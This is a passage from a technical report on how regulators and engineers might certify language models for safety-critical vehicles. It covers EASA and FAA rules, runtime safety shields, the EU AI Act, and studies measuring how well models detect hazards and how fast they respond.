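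Regulators are developing what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance. Developers would have to show that the training data suited the conditions in which the model will operate, that they controlled the training process, and that the finished model performs well on data not used in training. EASA also wants a measurable limit on how much worse the model might perform on new inputs than on its training data. None of the main documents is yet a finished set of rules for using a language model in an aircraft.

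EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviacionaldia, 2025) describes their technical scope as running from machine learning to generative AI, which would include language models. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

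In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which explores what later rules might contain, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft explicitly includes language models and would allow ready-made ones, but only with strict limits on how critical their task is and after careful performance tests.

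The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap gives priority to models that stay fixed in service over those that keep learning. It discusses language models as aids to developers and reviewers, not as flight controllers. The roadmap scheduled position papers on specific uses of machine learning for early 2026, but gave no date for the advisory circulars that would set out general guidance. It suggested that internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. At the end of September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

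Both authorities may eventually recognise the standard ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. It was planned for publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft in the autumn, with a target date of 31 December. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The model must stay fixed in service, and its software level can be no higher than C. The presentation does not mention language models.

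A general chat model would probably fall outside that first issue, because its makers usually follow the initial training on text with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later issue. A VLA trained only to copy recorded demonstrations would come closer to fitting, but many VLAs start from a language model that someone else trained. An aircraft maker using one of these would have to document data it had never seen, because EASA's guidance calls for a record of the whole process, from collecting the raw data to the finished model. The providers of the leading commercial models do not publish such a record.

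Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components at software level A or B, and the ED-324 committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work showing that some machine-learning systems, including one that reads runway signs, can fit conventional assurance up to level C. Certifiers might therefore be able to approve an advisory display fairly soon. A language model with unrestricted control of an airliner would have to meet level A, for which neither EASA nor the committee has an accepted method.

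### Whether a shield can carry the safety claim

Supporters of runtime control reasonably reply that if a small, fully verified shield blocks every dangerous command, the authority can examine the shield closely and worry much less about the model. ARP4754A, the aviation guideline for developing whole systems, already permits a similar division. When only a combined failure of two independent parts would be catastrophic, designers can develop one part to level A and the other to a level as low as C.

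If the model issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and the shield lets one in a million of these through, the system executes one dangerous command per billion hours, which matches the airliner target mentioned earlier. This holds only if the model and the shield fail independently. A sensor fault that misleads both once every 10 million hours would by itself raise the rate to 100 times the target. The shield therefore needs its own sensors, or at least a reliable way to detect bad readings.

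In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the backup behind such a monitor shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. A car still needs its main controller because a backup that brakes to a stop is safe in many situations but can't take the car anywhere. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to be able to fly to a runway and land. Once engineers have built and approved such a controller, the language model is worth adding only if it saves fuel, chooses better routes or handles unusual requests.

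A shield also cannot check what it cannot measure. If the model's camera is the only sensor on board that can recognise a vehicle on the runway, the shield will miss any vehicle that the model misses. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review that similarly found that, for certification in general, runtime monitoring meets some objectives but not all, and no single method is enough at every level.

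According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not let developers lower the level of a machine-learning component just because it is part of a larger system. That rule would not necessarily exclude credit for an independent shield, and mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 explores an independent oversight system for highly automated aircraft. But even with the division in ARP4754A, a model behind a level A shield would need level C evidence if a combined failure could be catastrophic. Developers can use a shield to support the claim that the aircraft stays within measurable limits. This makes the model's task easier to approve, but certifiers must still assess the model.

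### Cars and industrial plant

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which assigns a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. For each tool, developers consider whether it could introduce or miss an error and how likely they are to catch that error. If they are very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification, so code generated offline can follow much the same route to approval as in aviation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI inside the vehicle. In the European Union, an authority approves a new type of car before it goes on sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars and face recalls if the cars don't comply.

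The general standard for industrial plant is IEC 61508, which defines safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. It puts tools that contribute to the executable program, such as compilers, in its most demanding class, and a model that writes code would presumably belong there. On runtime use, the 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above, though it long predates today's models. Newer guidance on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC 22440, is being drafted. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix is not yet settled, but it could eventually let developers rely on a model's output without checking all of it.

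### Whether generated code is an AI system under EU law

The EU's AI Act may still apply if a company removes the model before deployment. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. If a language model wrote the cruise rule, the rule was not defined solely by people, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply.

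That does not make the cruise controller an AI system, because it would still have to meet the Act's definition. The finished program only multiplies two errors by 0.3 and adds the results. It infers nothing, and would work identically if an engineer had written it. The language model did the inferring, on another computer, before the car was built. Recitals also help to interpret a law but do not impose duties. On what seems the better reading, the Act covers the language model but not an ordinary program it generates.

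The opposite reading has some force because a network trained before deployment and then frozen can still be an AI system, so a program cannot be excluded just because it no longer changes. Some of the controllers described earlier are also harder to classify than the cruise rule. Ahmed and colleagues used an automatic search over simulated trials to set the weights in their robot programs, which is close to machine learning. Oksanen's tractor controller is a neural network, although language models chose its weights directly.

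According to mefby, EASA's draft similarly distinguishes systems that draw their own inferences from traditional programs in which people wrote every rule and can trace it. A generated program doesn't fit neatly into either category, since its rules are traceable but not handwritten. The case for treating it as conventional software would be stronger if an engineer reviewed each rule, linked it to a requirement and formally adopted it. DO-178C already requires most of this work.

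If a generated controller did count as a high-risk AI system, its developers would face duties on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. For aircraft and cars, the duties will mostly come through the rules for those industries. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for this purpose, so an aircraft maker has to follow EASA's timetable as well as the Act's.

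### Products approved so far

No certified safety-critical product is publicly known to have used a language model, either to write its control code offline or to make decisions at run time. Neither EASA's September 2026 paper nor the comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues names one. This is weak evidence that offline generation has not been used, because manufacturers do not normally publish how they drafted their code. A language model controlling a certified aircraft at run time would be much harder to overlook.

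The nearest precedent for offline generation may be ACAS X, the newest family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Older systems used logic that engineers built around particular scenarios. According to the FAA's roadmap, the latest standards replaced that logic with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. Computers thus helped produce the decision logic during development, and the aircraft carries the fixed result.

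For runtime models, the closest case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose a level D function so that a bad recommendation would do little harm and the pilot could ignore it. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how the company can show compliance, based on the network's design, training data and test results. The FAA made no concession for the network being only one part of a larger program. The network needed its own agreement with the regulator even though it is far smaller than a language model and does not control the aircraft.

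## What a fixed program cannot handle

Developers can get a fixed program approved because they decide beforehand which situations it must handle. Sooner or later, a situation arises that they left out. A car's software may misclassify a truck carrying unlit traffic lights as a junction with a power cut, or a picture of a stop sign on a billboard as a real sign. Supporters of runtime control argue that a language model can tell the difference because its training covered trucks, billboards and most other things that people write about.

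### Hazards that depend on meaning

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated driving scenes based on documented failures of self-driving cars, including the two above. Two conventional detectors, which look for statistical oddities in the output of the car's object recogniser, both flagged 40% of the dangerous scenes, with false alarms in 6% and 13% of the normal ones. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that interprets images, flagged 89% of the dangerous scenes when it reasoned in writing first, with false alarms in 10% of the normal ones.

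Fixed programs have similar problems on ships. A blue and white flag on a buoy means divers are in the water, but a program that uses only shapes and distances treats the flag as a small obstacle with open water around it. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 40 harbour scenes containing diver flags, people overboard, fires or warning signs. The model had to pick one of several short routes, all over open water, or hold position. At least 11 people judged which options were acceptable in each scene.

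The model's choice was acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for a rule that always took the route furthest to starboard and 45% for one that always held position. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap. In the ten fire scenes, a simulated boat following the model's choice was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while one that kept its course was 4.3 metres closer.

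These comparisons used simple alternatives, not commercial driving or navigation software, and better rules might close part of the gap. But other evidence suggests that fixed rules miss a lot. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a rule-based monitor flagged only 4 of 15 unsafe driving plans.

### False alarms and wrong choices

Models also miss hazards. Christensen and colleagues scored how well each answer described the danger and what to do about it. Across all models, 64% of the answers about diver flags fell in the lowest quarter of scores, compared with 1% of those about fires. The models were also better at describing a scene than at acting on it. The best models averaged 0.87 out of 1 for their descriptions, but no model chose an acceptable route in more than 68% of scenes.

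A language model can report hazards that do not exist. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o found 18 of 19 hazards but made four false reports, including one of a container of flammable liquid that was not in the picture. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) warns that robots asking a model to list every possible danger often take detours around things that only look dangerous.

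False alarms matter most when a monitor runs all the time. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that checks the road once or twice a second and triggers a fail-safe manoeuvre when it detects danger. On video clips from a British hazard perception test, the model flagged 51 of 66 hazards but also raised alarms in 84 of 180 normal cases. If one case in 1,000 on a real road were hazardous, these rates would produce about 600 false alarms for every correct one. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove some false alarms but delay the response.

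Runwal and colleagues wanted at least 80% of alarms to be genuine, and they report 82.8% on still photographs. But 79% of those photographs showed damaged roads, so a monitor that flagged every photograph would have scored 79%. On video, only 38% of alarms were genuine. Compressing the model's weights to four bits made it 10% faster on video but reduced the share of hazards it caught from 77% to 11%.

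### Giving a slow model time to think

Even an accurate model is little use if the car reaches the obstacle before the model answers. Sinha and colleagues addressed this with AESOP, a design that many later systems build on. It has a fast detector, a slow language model, and a planner that keeps safe options available while the language model works.

The detector compares each new scene with scenes the robot has already handled safely. A small language model converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then computes

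anomaly score = −(highest similarity to any stored scene)

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes fall below it. About one normal scene in 20 will therefore trigger an alarm, which at ten checks a second averages one every two seconds, though false alarms probably come in clusters.

An unusual scene may be harmless, so after an alarm the slow model decides whether the robot can carry on and, if not, which fallback it should use. In one test with image embeddings, false alarms rose from 5% to 57% when the stored scenes came from different routes, because the detector reacted to unfamiliar scenery.

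Meanwhile, the planner calculates a path to each available fallback. The paths begin with the same movements and separate only after the longest time the slow model should take to answer. The robot follows the shared part while it waits, so every fallback is still reachable when the answer comes.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s detects a strange object 80 metres ahead. Its fallback is to brake to a stop at 5 m/s², and the model needs 1.5 seconds to assess the object. If the car keeps its speed while waiting, it covers 37.5 metres and has 42.5 metres left, but it needs 62.5 metres to stop. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s² while waiting, it has 45.3 metres left and needs 45.2. It can then stop if the object is dangerous, or speed up again if the object is only a plastic bag. If the model took 3.1 seconds, the car would have to brake at about 3.6 m/s² during the wait, so a slower model means harder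 braking for every false alarm.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the fallback that the model chose. A planner that did not account for the model's delay did so in 23% of flights, and one that searched for an escape path only after detecting danger did so in 15%.

The 100% figure does not mean that the model chose well. In a separate test with written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. The guarantee also holds only if the model answers within the assumed time, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. Real calls from the drone's computer took an average of 18.9 seconds with GPT-4 and 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5. A practical design needs a default fallback for when the model answers late.

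### Doing the thinking in advance

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does most of the slow work before the alarm. While a drone flies normally, FORTRESS uses one model to find possible landing places and another to list possible dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". It then calibrates a fast check that compares the description of any nearby place with these dangers. For example, the check can accept a ladder but reject a person standing on one.

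Finding landing places took 5.8 seconds, and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds depending on the model. After an alarm, the drone needed 0.01 seconds for the safety check and 1.3 seconds to plan a path.

In a room under construction, FORTRESS's check recognised 82% of unsafe situations and 98% of safe ones with the best of three embedding models. With the other two, it recognised only 51% and 59% of the unsafe ones. A different model did best in a test with boats, so a developer could easily pick the wrong one. FORTRESS also treats dangerous areas as fixed circles and doesn't yet handle moving hazards.

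Language models can also help the offline approach. Before deployment, developers can ask one to list possible dangers, then write rules for situations they would have forgotten.

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed the large model from the car altogether. During training, a vision-language model judged every tenth frame of simulated drives involving emergency vehicles, roadworks or school buses, and a small neural network learned to reproduce those judgements. The small network answered in 9.4 milliseconds and was right on 90% of frames, while GPT-5-mini, accessed over the internet, took 2.9 seconds and was right on 94%.

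The small network's accuracy fell to 81% on differently designed scenes of the same three kinds, with only ten training clips each. In half an hour of normal driving, it raised false alarms on about 180 of 18,000 frames, or 1%. A hand-written baseline also caught every hazardous event, but only as each one began, while the network gave 2.5 seconds' warning on average. The network is useful for hazards that someone has already named, but the study doesn't show that it would recognise an entirely new one.

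### Writing new code during operation

The model can also write a program when the new situation arises. In *Code as Policies* (Liang et al., 2023), a model turned a typed instruction into a short Python program for a robot arm. Before running the program, the software checked that it imported nothing and did not use certain risky Python features. These checks protected the computer but did not test whether the arm's movement was safe.

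Some newer systems limit what the newly written code can do. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Code-as-Monitor, in which a model turns a failure condition into code that monitors the robot and halts it if the condition occurs. The code runs without further calls to the model. It never moves the robot, so a mistake can only cause a needless halt or miss a failure. Code-as-Monitor misses failures in which nothing visibly moves. The film-handling machine described earlier allows larger changes but tests each one in simulation first.

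A quick simulation gives far less assurance than testing before deployment. If a company runs 1,000 simulated cars at ten times normal speed for one minute, it gets 167 hours of driving. If the program never fails in that time, the earlier formula gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once every 56 hours. The airliner target of one failure per billion hours is about 18 million times stricter.

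Formal proof is less affected when code is written at run time, because a solver may be able to check a short program in seconds if engineers have already written the properties it must satisfy. For example, it could prove that a car's new planner always leaves room to brake. But the car needs new code because something unforeseen has happened, and the existing properties may not cover it. A proof about braking distance cannot establish that a diver flag means people are in the water. New code is therefore easiest to justify when it can only make the machine more cautious and when caution is safe in that situation.

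### Stopping, refitting and updating

Supporters of offline generation reply that a program does not have to understand a new situation if it can detect that something is wrong and stop. AESOP's fast detector could trigger a stop without any slow model. The argument is strong for a warehouse robot, which loses only a little time by stopping. It is weaker in fast traffic or in a harbour, where holding position was acceptable in only 45% of scenes. It also fails if the program does not detect the problem, as when it obeys the stop sign on the billboard.

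If the physics has changed but the program's rules are still right, engineers can refit its numerical parameters. Refitting restored the Flappy Bird program's full performance in three of five such cases. A car could similarly adjust its braking distances for worn brakes or a heavy load, within limits its developers have already checked.

When a car meets a situation that needs a new rule, the developers can collect its recording, have a model edit the program, verify the result and update every car. This suits a large fleet, because one car's difficult encounter can improve all the others. But the update comes too late for the first car, which a runtime model might have helped.

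#### What re-approval involves

Suppose the developers want the cruise controller to lengthen its time gap in rain. They could replace the fixed 1.5 seconds with

*T* = 1.5 + 0.3 × *r*

where *r* runs from 0 on a dry road to 1 in a downpour. They start with an impact analysis, which traces the changed line to its requirements and to every other part of the program that it affects. They then write a requirement for rain, test the new behaviour, including what happens if the rain sensor fails, and measure coverage and worst-case execution time again. Finally they repeat the affected tests on the car.

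A solver can prove that the new program gives the same commands as the old one whenever *r* is 0. Much of the evidence from dry roads then still applies, which is another advantage of small edits.

The change may also need outside approval. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, a carmaker must assess whether an update affects an approved system and, if it does, involve the approval authority.

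No standard sets a fixed time for this work. A small, isolated edit can reuse most of the old evidence, but a serious change to a critical function can take much longer. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020, though this is an extreme case because that period also covered a redesign, flight tests and new pilot training. Even a few weeks would be too long for a car already facing the problem, but may be acceptable for the rest of the fleet if those cars can stop safely in the meantime.

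### Comparing candidates with few trials

A model can propose many versions of an update, but testing each on a robot is expensive. *Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2026) describes a method for learning as much as possible from each trial. The language model receives a description of a task and outputs seven weights rather than code. The weights determine how a conventional planner balances goals such as reaching the target and saving effort.

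A small neural network predicts from the task description how well the resulting controller will perform, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each trial, the software compares the prediction with the result and corrects the network. It then picks the next trial by maximising

information gained − λ × remaining unpredictability

with both quantities scaled from 0 to 1. A description unlike those already tested promises more information. The second term is larger when predictions for similar descriptions have had scattered errors, even after the software corrects any consistent bias. The number λ sets how strongly the method avoids such cases.

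The method needed 44 trials to reduce the average squared error by 9%. Choosing descriptions as different as possible from earlier ones took 51 trials, choosing those with the most predictable results took 126, and random choice did not achieve that reduction within the 400 trials reported. With several drones and legged robots working in parallel, the best version of the method took 9 rounds, half as many as the next-best method.

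But the predictions were still poor. At best they explained 21% of the variation in scores, up from 13% before the trials, and the typical error was about 0.24, so the network could not reliably distinguish a controller that would score 0.6 from one that would score 0.8. The score covers reaching the target, speed, effort and smoothness, with no separate measure of safety. The method also avoids unpredictable cases, which may be the ones a safety engineer most wants to test. Developers could use it to decide which drafts to try first, but the chosen draft would still need the full set of checks.

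### When there is nowhere safe to stop

Writing the code offline is harder to defend for aircraft, because a fixed program cannot respond to an unforeseen failure by simply stopping the vehicle. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low, and an airliner's backup controller has to be able to land the plane. The developers must make that backup work even after a failure they did not foresee, which is much harder than writing a program that applies the brakes.

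A runtime model is more useful for choosing where to land, because the choice may depend on a fire, a flood or a message that no program was written to interpret. An airliner can often circle for several minutes, so a model that takes 20 seconds may be fast enough. But a wrong choice is harder to undo. GPT-4 dismissed 11% of the dangerous situations in the air taxi test, and a newer model would have to dismiss far fewer to be trusted with passengers.

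When a slow model has time to respond, a person may too. Christensen and colleagues want their model to look after a ship only until a remote operator takes over. They cite experiments suggesting that operators of inland vessels need more than 20 seconds to do so, and a survey of merchant ships suggesting that it takes minutes. GPT-5 took 16 seconds in the main test and a slower setting took about 30 in sea trials, so an alert operator might sometimes act first. The model is more useful when one operator watches many ships or the radio link fails.

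Fixed programs and run-time language models both need a reachable fallback. AESOP's guarantee holds only if the aircraft starts with at least one, and the planner may have to drop others as fuel runs down. Over an ocean, there may be only one airport within range. The language model then has no choice of destination to make, and the outcome depends on whether the conventional flight controls can get the aircraft there.
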